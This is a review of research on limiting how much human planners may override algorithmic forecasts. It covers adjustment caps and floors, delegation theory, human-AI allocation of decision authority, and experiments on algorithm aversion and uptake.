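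When free to override the algorithm, the planner who makes large mistakes adds 20² = 400 to the squared error in a tenth of cases, an average of 40 per case. A ban on overrides prevents those mistakes but also the small corrections, which adds 4² = 16 in the other nine tenths of cases, an average of 14.4. The cap allows every small correction and limits each mistake to 5, which adds 5² = 25 in a tenth of cases, an average of 2.5.

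The cap works poorly for the other planner. It lets through all the small mistakes (14.4) and cuts each correction of 20 down to 5, which leaves a miss of 15 in a tenth of cases (22.5). No cap of any size would beat complete freedom for this planner. The floor, however, removes every mistake and keeps every correction.

The two planners' adjustment logs would look identical, so a company has to compare its staff's forecast changes with actual sales to choose between a cap and a floor. The frequency and size of the changes aren't enough. Fildes and Goodwin made that comparison, and the companies they studied looked more like the planner who makes small mistakes and large corrections.

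A count limit can work like a floor. If a planner sees 100 forecasts at once, may change ten and picks the ten largest adjustments, the results match the floor's row of the table, 54.4 for one planner and 0 for the other. A planner who could tell which adjustments were sound would do much better, but wouldn't have made the mistakes even without a limit.

These figures also assume that people drop any change smaller than the floor. Many students in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment instead enlarged their changes to get around it. If the planner with the small mistakes did the same, raising each blocked change from 4 to 6, the average would be 32.4, more than twice the figure for complete freedom.

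### Delegation to someone who wants a different answer

Economists have studied a similar problem, called *delegation*, since the 1970s. A company needs a decision from an employee who is better informed but wants something slightly different. The company can't tie pay to the decision, so it can only choose which decisions to permit. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) credits Bengt Holmström with the first analysis, in 1977. Holmström proved that the company should permit an *interval*, meaning every decision within some range and none outside it, if all situations in a range are equally likely, losses grow with the square of the error, and the employee's bias is constant.

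An example shows where to set the edge of the interval. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 600 units, and the correction needed is equally likely to be anything from −50 to +50. The planner knows the right correction but always wants 20 units more, perhaps because empty shelves draw angrier complaints than leftover stock. If the planner can make any change, this bias adds 20² = 400 to the expected squared error. Banning all changes adds 833. The best rule allows any reduction but caps increases at 30 units, which adds only 293.

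The limit is 30 because that is the average correction needed when the planner hits it. This happens whenever the needed correction is above 10, so the company can infer that the correction lies between 10 and 50. A tighter limit would block too many good increases, and a looser one would let through too much bias. In this example the best limit is always 50 minus the bias, so a planner with a bias of 50 or more shouldn't be able to raise the forecast at all.

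Holmström's result supports something like an adjustment cap, but only on adjustments in the direction of the bias. A cap that also stops this planner from making large reductions would only do harm. Later work has found that intervals remain best under much broader conditions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that it is enough for the two sides' preferences to be sufficiently aligned. However, Ball and Gao cite a result that permitting only two decisions can be best when the employee's bias changes sharply with the situation.

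In these models, the employee is biased but never mistaken. The theory therefore doesn't cover a planner who is only noisy, or one whose small changes are all errors, for whom a floor on the size of changes works perfectly. Delegation theory is a better guide to sales staff who want high forecasts for their own reasons than to staff who are doing their best but overreacting.

### When the planner has to find things out

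In Holmström's model, the planner already has the information. In practice, someone has to phone the supermarket to ask about the promotion, and a limit on overriding the algorithm affects whether that call is worth making.

Ball and Gao study an employee who starts with no special knowledge and chooses how hard to investigate, with more effort giving a better chance of learning the truth. The employee works harder when knowing the truth would lead to a much better result for them than deciding without it. The company can therefore encourage effort by making uninformed decisions worse for the employee. If the employee's bias is small enough, the best set of permitted decisions excludes those above a cap and those close to the choice the employee would prefer when uninformed.

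A planner with a bias of 20 and no news would most like to choose 620. A company might forbid everything between 610 and 630, so that an uninformed planner has to pick a number they don't like. The drawback is that an informed planner may sometimes want 620 as well, and Ball and Gao show that the best rule can forbid a decision that both sides would prefer once the facts are known. The gap resembles an adjustment floor, but it penalizes planners for being uninformed, whereas a floor penalizes tinkering and always lets an uninformed planner keep the algorithm's forecast.

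Requiring paperwork can also discourage some decisions. In Ambrus and Egorov's *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (2009), the company can attach tedious, unproductive work to certain choices. The best contract can include this work even though the company indirectly bears some of the burden. This is an argument for making planners write down their reasons even if nobody reads them.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a person or an AI should have the final say over a company's decision. The AI finds the company's best option with a fixed probability and no effort. The person is more likely to learn what the options are worth the harder they work, but would then choose a personal favourite that is slightly worse for the company. The one without the final say can still report what it has found.

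Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time. The person's favourite option gives the company 90% of the most it could get, and the company's favourite gives the person 50% of the most they could get. Under a simple version of Athey and colleagues' effort cost, the results are:

| Who decides | Chance that the person learns the options' value | Company's payoff, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
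| Person | 70% | 81% |
| AI | 40% | 74% |
| AI, if the person worked just as hard | 70% | 85% |

When the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only in the 40% of cases where the AI finds nothing. The person therefore works less and the company ends up worse off, even though the AI looks like the better decision-maker as long as the person keeps working. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". The person also puts in less effort as the AI gets better, and they show that a company can sometimes gain by choosing a less reliable AI than it could have had.

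An adjustment cap lies between these two arrangements, and it weakens the incentive unevenly. If a promotion calls for a correction of 100 units and the cap is 20, a planner who learns about it can reduce the squared error only from 10,000 to 6,400, so the cap removes nearly two thirds of the benefit of finding out. It removes none of the benefit when the correction needed is 20 units or less. A cap should therefore discourage planners from looking for the kind of news that software is most likely to miss, at least if they care about accuracy and not just about getting through the list.

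### When overriding is allowed but risky

Companies can restrict overrides without writing a rule. Planners may have to explain a wrong forecast to a manager if they changed it, but can blame the software if they didn't.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who must either jail or release a defendant. Suppose that releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime is three times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't have. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail. The judge treats the recommendation as evidence, which is useful, but also expects trouble if they release the defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant commits a crime. If the two mistakes count as 3 and 1, and the judge counts that trouble as an extra 4, the judge will release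 only defendants whose risk is 12.5% or less. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20%, after considering everything including the recommendation, will therefore jail the defendant despite thinking release would be better.

The more a judge stands to suffer personally from an override that turns out badly, the more closely they follow the algorithm and the worse their decisions become, because they use less of their own information. In some settings the judge would do better with no recommendation at all. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the recommendation that judges are more afraid to override less often, or having the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, arrive at a related division of labour, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest.

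The judge in this model has no bias of their own for the pressure to correct. A planner with a strong upward bias might forecast better if overrides carried some risk. But a company that punishes failed overrides should be careful about adding a cap, since its staff may already be making too few corrections.

### Naive advice weighting

Planners can misuse an algorithm even if they have no bias and don't fear blame. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use roughly the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this *naive advice weighting*.

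Suppose a planner always submits the midpoint between their own estimate and the software's forecast, and the software forecasts sales of 600 for each of two products. For the first, an ordinary product, the planner estimates 560 from past sales, but the software has analysed the same sales better and 600 is right. The planner submits 580, relying too little on the software, when they should have accepted its forecast. For the second, the planner knows about a promotion and correctly expects 700. The same habit leads them to submit 650, relying too much on the software, when they should have ignored its forecast.

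In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues had participants predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%. In another experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the algorithm used, which reduced error by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. This makes sense because a planner who can see that promotions aren't among the inputs knows when to depart from the forecast. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm's prediction, which reduced error by 34%.

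The method in the third experiment is close to asking the planner only for s. The planner estimates that the promotion will add 100 units and adds that to 600, rather than forecasting all of next month's sales and then compromising. The planner's unreliable reading of past sales therefore doesn't affect the forecast.

A related mistake is *correlation neglect*, or treating overlapping information as if it were independent. The planner's guess of 560 and the software's 600 come from the same sales history, so averaging them counts that history twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who combine their own information with an AI's imperfectly. One of the two main factors in whether the AI helps them is how much it adds to what they already know.

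If people do average in this way, caps are a poor remedy. With a cap of 20 units, the planner can still send out 580 for the ordinary product, but has to cut the promotion forecast from 650 to 620, when 700 was right. A floor of 31 units would block the pointless change and allow the useful one, though it couldn't turn 650 into 700. This holds only if private information leads to bigger disagreements with the algorithm than guessing does. If the planner's guesses about ordinary products were wild and the private information was minor, a cap would be better.

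Naive advice weighting also means that lower reliance variability is not always better. The halfway planner has a WOA of 0.5 every time and so a variability of zero, while a planner who handled both products correctly would have a WOA of 1 for one and 0 for the other. If staff reliance became steadier after a company introduced a limit, the company would need to know whether the lost variation had been noise or judgment before calling the change an improvement. The weight people give advice is not constant, and in Schultze and colleagues' experiments it changed with the distance between the advice and the first answer. Balakrishnan and colleagues' argument requires only that the weight does not follow the value of what the person knows.

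### How people might react to losing authority

The models above mostly treat the planner as someone who wants particular forecasts and works out how to get them. Psychologists and experimental economists have proposed several other ways people might react to a limit, and these lead to different predictions about uptake, average reliance and variability.

**The value of control.** People may want the final say for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that most participants in their experiment valued the right to decide more than the money it was likely to earn them. Owens and colleagues (2014) found that people would give up some expected earnings to bet on their own answer to a quiz question instead of a partner's, and called the amount they gave up a *control premium*. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes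 of algorithm aversion, as when drivers find their own way instead of using a navigation app.

Better results can compensate for a loss of control. In three experiments reported in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 841 people read about an algorithm and a human expert and said which they would choose. The descriptions varied in how much control each option left the user and how good its results were, and both affected people's choices. In the investment experiment, the 211 participants showed no clear preference for the human as such. Because these were imagined choices about investing and dating, they provide some evidence about uptake but none about how closely people would follow an algorithm once they had it.

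**Reactance** is the urge to resist a perceived loss of freedom, and it may lead people to do the opposite of what they are told. A planner with a cap of 20 might start using all 20 units on principle. There is little evidence that people react this way to algorithms. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions in which people had divided money between themselves and a stranger, then used it to predict the range in which each new participant's gift would fall. Seeing the prediction did not significantly change how often people gave an amount outside that range, though participants who scored high on a reactance questionnaire did depart from it by giving less. But the AI was predicting their behaviour, not advising them, and they could give whatever they liked. A cap threatens people's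 freedom much more directly, so the experiment may understate how strongly they would react to one.

**Shifted responsibility.** Some people would gladly have less authority because it brings blame. Sunstein and Gaffe mention an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong, and McLaughlin and Spiess's judge does much the same. A tight limit gives such people a rule to point to. But a limit can also encourage people to override the algorithm. Once the company has announced that changes of up to 20 units are fine, a nervous planner who used to accept every forecast may feel safe enough to start making changes.

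**Reduced effort.** Athey and colleagues predict that people will put in less effort when they lose authority. This may hold for planners who find the work tedious as well as for those who calculate its benefits. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's description of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This fits the idea that people do less when the AI is good, but it doesn't test the effect of losing authority, because the experiment varied the AI help and not what the recruiters were allowed to do.

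Researchers have applied these ideas mainly to uptake, so most of the other predictions in the table are inferences from how each reaction is supposed to work.

| Explanation | Uptake when the limit tightens | Average reliance among users | Reliance variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of control | Falls, especially once people have no say at all | Rises only as far as the limit forces it | No clear prediction |
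| Reactance | Falls | Stays as low as the limit permits | Low, if people always go to the limit |
| Shifted responsibility | Holds steady or rises | High where overriding is risky, lower where the rule makes it safe | Falls, if blame used to differ from case to case |
| Reduced effort | Holds steady or rises | Rises further than the limit requires | Low, because people accept nearly everything |

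The explanations differ most clearly on uptake. A company that tightens its limit on overrides should see planners abandon the software if they value control or resent losing it, but keep using it if they want protection from blame or less work. People in the first group might also differ greatly in how they respond to a small concession. Someone who just wants a say may be satisfied with being allowed to change the recommendation by up to 5 units, whereas someone who minds the restriction itself may find that cap more insulting than a rule that everybody must accept the recommendation.

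Among people who do use the algorithm, reactance and reduced effort predict opposite effects on average reliance. A tight cap raises WOA in either case, but people should use close to 100% of the permitted adjustment under reactance and close to none of it under reduced effort. The two theories also predict different behavior after the company lifts the cap. A resentful planner should go back to overriding, perhaps more than before, while one who has stopped checking the promotions calendar should keep accepting forecasts.

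Measuring how much a person's adjustments vary won't distinguish between the two reactions, because both make the person more predictable. In one, the person adjusts the algorithm's number by the maximum the cap allows, and in the other, they accept it unchanged.

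## Experiments on whether people adopt an algorithm they can only partly change

Researchers can test whether people reject an algorithm when they have little say over its output by offering it under different rules and counting how many accept. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran the experiments that most later work copies. Their journal article has three studies. Their earlier manuscript has four because it includes an air travel task that they later moved to the article's supplement, so Study 2 in the article is Study 3 in the manuscript.

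### Predicting students' test scores

In Study 1, 288 people with an average age of 22 sat in a university laboratory and predicted how 20 real American high school students had done on a standardised maths test, giving each a percentile from 1 to 100. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. A statistical model, built on data from thousands of students, used only the same nine facts. The researchers described the model as sophisticated but told all participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

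Participants received $10 for an hour in the laboratory, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus was $5 if their forecasts missed by no more than 5 percentiles on average, $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, and nothing beyond 25. Someone as accurate as the model would have received a $2 bonus.

Before they started, participants in three of the four groups chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. In the group that could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% in the group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% in the group that could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The fourth group did not make this choice, but saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

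The group that couldn't change the model's forecasts also made larger errors and earned smaller bonuses than each of the other groups. Its members were no worse at forecasting, but more of them had chosen not to use the model, and people who made that choice never saw its forecasts. In the group that could change the model's forecasts freely, no one's average error exceeded 28 percentiles.

This choice is more restrictive than the one a demand planner faces, because a planner who distrusts the software can still look at its forecast. The must-accept option was also unattractive for reasons that have little to do with control. People who chose it still had to enter 20 forecasts of their own without seeing the model's, and those forecasts didn't affect their pay. People who adopted the model under a cap saw its forecasts, and their adjustments could affect their pay. The wording also differed,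 with one group told they could "use only the statistical model's estimated percentiles" and the other that they could adjust them "if need be". Some of the increase in adoption from 32% to 76% may come from a dislike of pointless work or from curiosity about what the model would predict.

### How small the say can be

In Study 2, Dietvorst and his colleagues varied the size of the cap. They recruited 816 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $1 plus a bonus of up to $0.50 for the same kind of forecasting. When participants couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. That share was 71% with a cap of either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% with a cap of 2.

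Permission to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles could add almost nothing to participants' pay. If the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average and someone moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall to 15.5, which paid the same $0.20. Yet this permission raised uptake by 21 percentage points, and widening the cap to 10 percentiles added only 3 more. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast rather than greater control. This fits the idea that people value having a say for its own sake. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people find a very tight cap more insulting than having no say at all, unless few people react that way.

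The evidence that slight control is enough to get people to adopt an algorithm comes mostly from the roughly 200 people who could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles. With groups of that size, true uptake could be about 12 percentage points lower under a cap of 2 than under a cap of 10. Dietvorst and his colleagues also point out that fewer people might have chosen the algorithm with a cap of 1, and more with a cap of 20.

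A further study offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either the model or another person, and told them that both missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and uptake of the other person's from 21% to 41%. Because the two increases are about the same size, people seem readier to commit to any outside forecast if they can alter it a little. Being able to make small changes may therefore have overcome a general reluctance to take advice rather than an aversion to algorithms in particular.

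### What people did within the cap

The people who adopted the model in Study 2 changed its forecasts by an average of 5.00 percentiles under the cap of 10 (50% of the adjustment they were allowed), 2.61 under the cap of 5 (52%) and 1.33 under the cap of 2 (67%). The researchers were surprised that people with tighter caps didn't adjust closer to the limit, since those with a cap of 10 moved forecasts by about 5.

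But an average of 5 doesn't mean that anyone wanted to move each forecast by 5. The table compares the averages in Study 2 with those of three imaginary participants.

| Participant | Cap of 10 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants to move the forecast by 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Accepts half the forecasts and wants to move the rest by 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Picks a permitted whole number at random | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
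| Average in Study 2 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The results fit the steady participant poorly. They are much closer to the participant who switches between accepting a forecast and changing it a lot, and to the one who picks at random. So reliance may have varied a great deal from one forecast to the next, but the averages aren't enough to prove it. A group would have the same averages if half its members accepted every forecast and the other half always made the largest change allowed. Those who accepted every forecast would fit the theory that people put in less effort when they lose authority, and the others would fit the theory that they resist. Telling these possibilities apart would require data on each person's individual adjustments.

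Tighter caps kept adopters closer to the model at little or no cost in uptake, which made a difference to the groups as a whole. Forecasts in the groups with caps of 5 and 2 were significantly closer to the model's than those in the must-accept group. In the group with a cap of 10 they were not. A rough calculation suggests why. In Study 1, people who forecast without seeing the model ended up 18.7 percentiles away from it on average. If the same was true of everyone who turned the model down in Study 2, the average distance for each whole group would be:

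| Rule | Turned the model down | Average change by adopters | Average distance for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must accept | 53% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Cap of 10 | 29% | 5.00 | 9.0 |
| Cap of 5 | 29% | 2.61 | 7.3 |
| Cap of 2 | 32% | 1.33 | 6.9 |

When changes were capped at 10, more people adopted the model, which brought the group closer to it, but the adopters' changes reversed most of that shift.

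Accuracy still improved under all three caps, because slightly changing an imprecise forecast does little harm. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 17.5 percentiles on average, its errors follow a bell curve, and people's changes are unrelated to those errors. Changing every forecast by 5 percentiles would raise the average error only to about 18, while changing every forecast by 18.7 would raise it to about 23. In a task like this one, a company gains more by persuading a few people to use the model than by preventing many small changes to its forecasts.

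### Who is missing from these averages

The average adjustments cover only the people who chose the model. Those who refused it probably included many who disagreed with it strongly or thought highly of their own judgment, and they might have made the biggest changes. If a company imposed a cap of 10 on everyone, the average change could therefore be larger than 5. In the extreme case, where the 29% who refused always changed the model's answer by the full 10, the average would be about 6.5.

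This *selection effect* also distorts comparisons between rules. In Study 1, people who adopted the model under the cap changed its forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average, compared with 8.18 in the group that could change them freely. The cap must explain part of that gap, since it ruled out large changes. But the capped average also leaves out the quarter of the group that didn't want the model, while the other average includes everyone in its group. The three caps in Study 2 are easier to compare with one another because nearly the same share of people adopted the model under each, although the kinds of people who adopted it may still have differed between caps.

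The people who refuse the model can also differ between rules. In the manuscript's air travel study, people who refused the model when they could change a limited number of its forecasts missed by 9.02 places on average. Those who refused it when they would have had to accept every forecast missed by 7.70. Neither group saw the model's forecasts, so the rule is unlikely to have made anyone worse at the task. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who refused even a flexible model may have been more careless forecasters.

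Comparing everyone assigned to one rule with everyone assigned to another avoids the problem, because assignment is random. This comparison works for accuracy and overall distance from the model, but it doesn't show how the people who refused would have behaved under the cap. To find that out, researchers have to impose a rule without letting participants opt out, as Dietvorst and his colleagues did in the first round of Study 3.

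### Size caps and count limits

In Study 1, about the same share of people chose to use the algorithm under a cap (76%) as under a count limit (73%). The article reports that these people changed its forecasts by similar amounts on average, 4.71 percentiles under the cap and 5.29 under the count limit. The manuscript gives 10.58 for the count limit because it averages over only the 10 forecasts each person was allowed to change, while the article averages over all 20.

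When people were limited in how many forecasts they could change, they moved the ones they altered by 12.5 percentiles on average, compared with 5.2 when the size of each change was capped. The count limit also left at least half of the model's forecasts unchanged. Reliance should therefore vary much more from forecast to forecast under a count limit than under a cap, even when average reliance is nearly the same.

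People made 8.54 of their ten allowed changes on average, and only 39% used all ten. The count limit didn't lead them to make larger changes than they would have made anyway. Since they could choose which forecasts to alter, the fair comparison is with the ten largest changes that each person made in the free group. Those averaged 12.82 percentiles, compared with 10.58 under the count limit.

The air travel study gave a clearer reason to prefer caps. On Mechanical Turk, 1,040 people ranked American states from 1 to 50 by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011. They saw each state's name, its number of major airports and its rank on population, income and a few other measures. The model's estimates were off by 4.3 places on average. Among people who could not change the estimates, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 75% of those who could adjust each estimate by up to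 5 places and 77% of those who could change up to ten estimates.

Far more people chose to use the model under the count limit than under the must-accept rule, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Many of those who adopted the model under the count limit used their changes to move far from it, by 5.4 places per altered forecast, compared with 2.4 under the cap. The capped group was slightly more accurate than both, but the differences could be due to chance. The group that could change every forecast was clearly more accurate than the must-accept and count-limit groups, probably because everyone in it saw the model's numbers.

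After another supplementary study in which limiting the number of changes raised uptake without improving accuracy, Dietvorst and his colleagues concentrated on limiting the size of each change. Their reasons apply to tasks in which large changes are usually mistakes. In the test-score task, participants had little basis for a correction of 12 percentiles because they had no information that the model lacked. A planner who has heard about a promotion that the model doesn't account for does have a basis for a large correction. Dietvorst and his colleagues acknowledge that a tight constraint may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

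### Control over the output or over the model

If people only want some part in the process, a company might let them influence how the algorithm works and then require them to use its forecasts. This would prevent them from making individual forecasts worse by changing them.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 157 students at a German university, who forecast the price of an invented share over ten rounds. Four factors and a random element determined the price. A computer program used the factors as well as possible, and the researchers told the students that it had earned at least half of the maximum payment in 70% of cases. As in the American experiments, the students decided once, at the start, whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the program's.

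Of the students who could not influence the program at all, 44% chose it. Among those who could change each of its forecasts by up to €5, 69% chose the program; the share price averaged €100. A third group could choose one of four settings for how strongly the program responded to market sentiment, but then had to accept its forecasts. In this group, 58% chose the program.

Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results, and that influence over the inputs is a poor substitute. The evidence for the second claim is weak. With only about 52 students in each group, the rise from 44% to 58% could be due to chance, but so could the difference between 58% and 69%. The experiment replicates the effect of a cap but doesn't show how much worse control over inputs is, if it is worse at all.

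The cap reduced accuracy very little. Students who adopted the program with the cap changed its forecasts by €2.11 on average and missed the price by €13.52. Students who accepted its forecasts unchanged missed by €13.40, and students who relied on their own forecasts missed by €18.28.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, distinguish *outcome control*, a say in how a model's predictions enter the final decision, from *process control*, a say in how the model is built, including which factors it uses and which learning algorithm trains it. They repeated the earlier work on outcome control and added new tests of process control, recruiting participants through the online services Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

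Their results only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they stress how hard such findings are to reproduce. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier workshop version, also discusses the difficulty of replicating studies with online workers. Process control reduced aversion when people could choose the training algorithm, but not when they could change the inputs. People with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one of them. Similarly, in the results for caps of different sizes, a little control raised uptake, but more control raised it hardly any further.

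### A replication from 2025

Companies often hope that explaining an algorithm will make staff more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared explaining an algorithm with letting people adjust it, in a preregistered experiment. The 280 participants, recruited on Prolific, predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The algorithm was a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate effect for each factor, so simple graphs can show exactly how it works. Half the participants saw those graphs. All of them were told that the model's predictions were off by 80 bikes on average.

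When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51% chose to use it. When they could change the predictions by up to 50 bikes, 74% did. The graphs made no clear difference, as 64% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. But the graphs were a weak form of explanation because they described the model in general, not the prediction at hand. Nobody checked whether participants studied them, either.

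The accuracy results complicate the case for caps, because the group that could change the predictions freely had the lowest average error. Its error was 100 bikes, compared with 110 in the capped group and 128 in the must-accept group. Chance could explain the difference between the capped and free groups, but free changes may have helped because everyone in the free group saw the model's predictions. A quarter of the capped group chose to work without them, so the cap could not keep their forecasts near the model's. Errors also varied much less from person to person in the free group (a standard deviation of 26 bikes, against 55 in the capped group).

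The table sets the caps from these experiments beside the average error of each model.

| Task | Cap | Cap as a share of the model's average error | Uptake, must accept | Uptake with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Test scores, online | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Test scores, online | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Test scores, online | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
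| Air passengers | 5 places | 116% | 47% | 75% |
| Share prices | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bike rentals | 50 bikes | 63% | 51% | 74% |

Outside the laboratory study, where unusually few people accepted the unchangeable model, a cap consistently raised uptake, by 21 to 28 points across four different tasks. But most of the caps left people a good deal of room. In the air travel study, the permitted change was larger than the model's average error, so a participant could in principle have fully corrected a typical mistake. Only the 2-percentile cap limited people to changes that were tiny by comparison.

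All of these algorithms were numerical forecasting models, not large language models. Chatbots often give advice as text, and a limit such as "no more than 5 units away" has no obvious equivalent for text, so the size of the effect may be different with chatbots.

### When the alternative is another person's forecast

In most of these experiments people chose between a model and their own judgment, so confidence in themselves could look like distrust of the model. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) removed that problem by letting people choose between recommendations from the statistical model and those from someone who had done the task earlier. They gave the test-score task to 292 people in Zurich, most of them students. Participants knew that both sources missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers selected recommendations so that the two sources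 never differed by more than 2 percentiles for the same student.

One group had to submit whatever the source recommended, and the other could change it by any amount, so the experiment tested complete freedom to adjust rather than capped adjustments. The group that could not adjust chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and freedom to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points.

The increase is much smaller than those in the table because people could adjust the advice from both sources. This also made the human's recommendations more attractive, so the 7 points measure only the extra benefit to the algorithm. Dietvorst and his colleagues found no extra benefit when they compared a model with another person. Together, the two experiments suggest that people want to be able to adjust advice from any source, and want this at most slightly more when the advice comes from an algorithm.

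People who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them. They were slightly less accurate than people who couldn't, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4, but they were more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 compared with 41 on a 100-point scale).

Sele and Chugunova found that people changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. When people changed a recommendation, they also adjusted the bad ones less (9.6 percentiles) than the better ones (11.3). The researchers conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake" on bad recommendations.

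That result is discouraging for anyone who wants human reviewers to catch an algorithm's worst mistakes, but these reviewers had little chance of doing so. They saw the same nine facts as the model, and nothing on the screen showed when a student had done far better or worse than those facts suggested. Probably nobody could have predicted most of the large errors, so better reviewers with the same information might also have caught few of them. Lack of information would explain why people didn't change the bad recommendations more often than the others, but not why they changed them slightly less often and by smaller amounts. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone, which may account for some of the difference.

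The experiment allows a check on selection, because in 40% of cases the researchers gave people in the adjustable group the source they had not chosen. People changed 65% of recommendations from an imposed source and 62% from a chosen one, and neither the size of the changes nor the accuracy of the results differed. Choosing an advisor seems to have had little effect on how people used its advice. This only partly eases the concern about selection in the earlier experiments, because everyone in Zurich had to take advice from one of the sources, while the American averages left out people who had refused the model altogether.

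### From one choice to repeated use

Nearly all these participants chose before seeing any forecasts. They knew the model's average error but hadn't seen it make a large error about a particular student. In the experiments that made algorithm aversion widely known, seeing an algorithm err made people less willing to use it. Sele and Chugunova let people choose again before every five students but never told them how accurate the forecasts had been, so participants couldn't learn from the results.

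Uptake is therefore good evidence of how many people would sign up for a tool under a given rule, but weak evidence of what happens afterwards or whether the tool helps. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiation, draws on earlier research to argue that people choose a way of working partly to save effort, so the most popular arrangement may not be the most effective.

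The pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* shows how adoption of an algorithm can change when people choose repeatedly and see the results. Participants played five games as one of two firms selling the same product, and the firm with the lower price won all the customers. Of the 300 participants, 200 could adopt a pricing algorithm at the start of each game. It had learned from simulated markets to keep the price at the most profitable level for both firms, and to respond to a rival's price cut with a low price. Half of the 200 had to accept the algorithm's prices until the game ended if they adopted it, while the other half could override any of them.

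Uptake was significantly higher among people who could override the algorithm, consistent with the forecasting experiments. But it fell over the five games under both rules. Across all games and rules, it ranged from 45% to 86%. Normann and colleagues, who ran the experiment, attribute part of the decline to the overrides. Participants repeatedly replaced the algorithm's prices and undercut rivals who were charging the high price, which made the algorithm less rewarding to use. By the last game, prices were lower than in markets where nobody had an algorithm.

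Demand planners might not lose interest in the same way, because they have no rival who profits when the software keeps to its forecast. But the experiment shows that people who adopt an algorithm because they can change it can also undo the results that made it worth adopting. A study of a single choice can't reveal this risk.

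## Experiments that follow reliance over many decisions

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a limit on overriding makes a person's reliance steadier. Researchers would have to assign people at random to different levels of decision authority, follow each of them through a long series of predictions, and report both their average reliance and how much it varied. The idea that limits reduce this variability is inferred partly from group averages and partly from the fact that caps narrow the range of recorded answers, whatever people want.

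Few experiments track how reliance changes over time. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session of 30 decisions, gave participants no practice and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave that feedback in any condition, and only 3 of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from one decision to the next. The other seven reported averages, which would be the same whether a group went from ignoring the AI to copying it or moved halfway toward its advice every time. Methods are still developing, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends what such experiments should estimate and how to design them.

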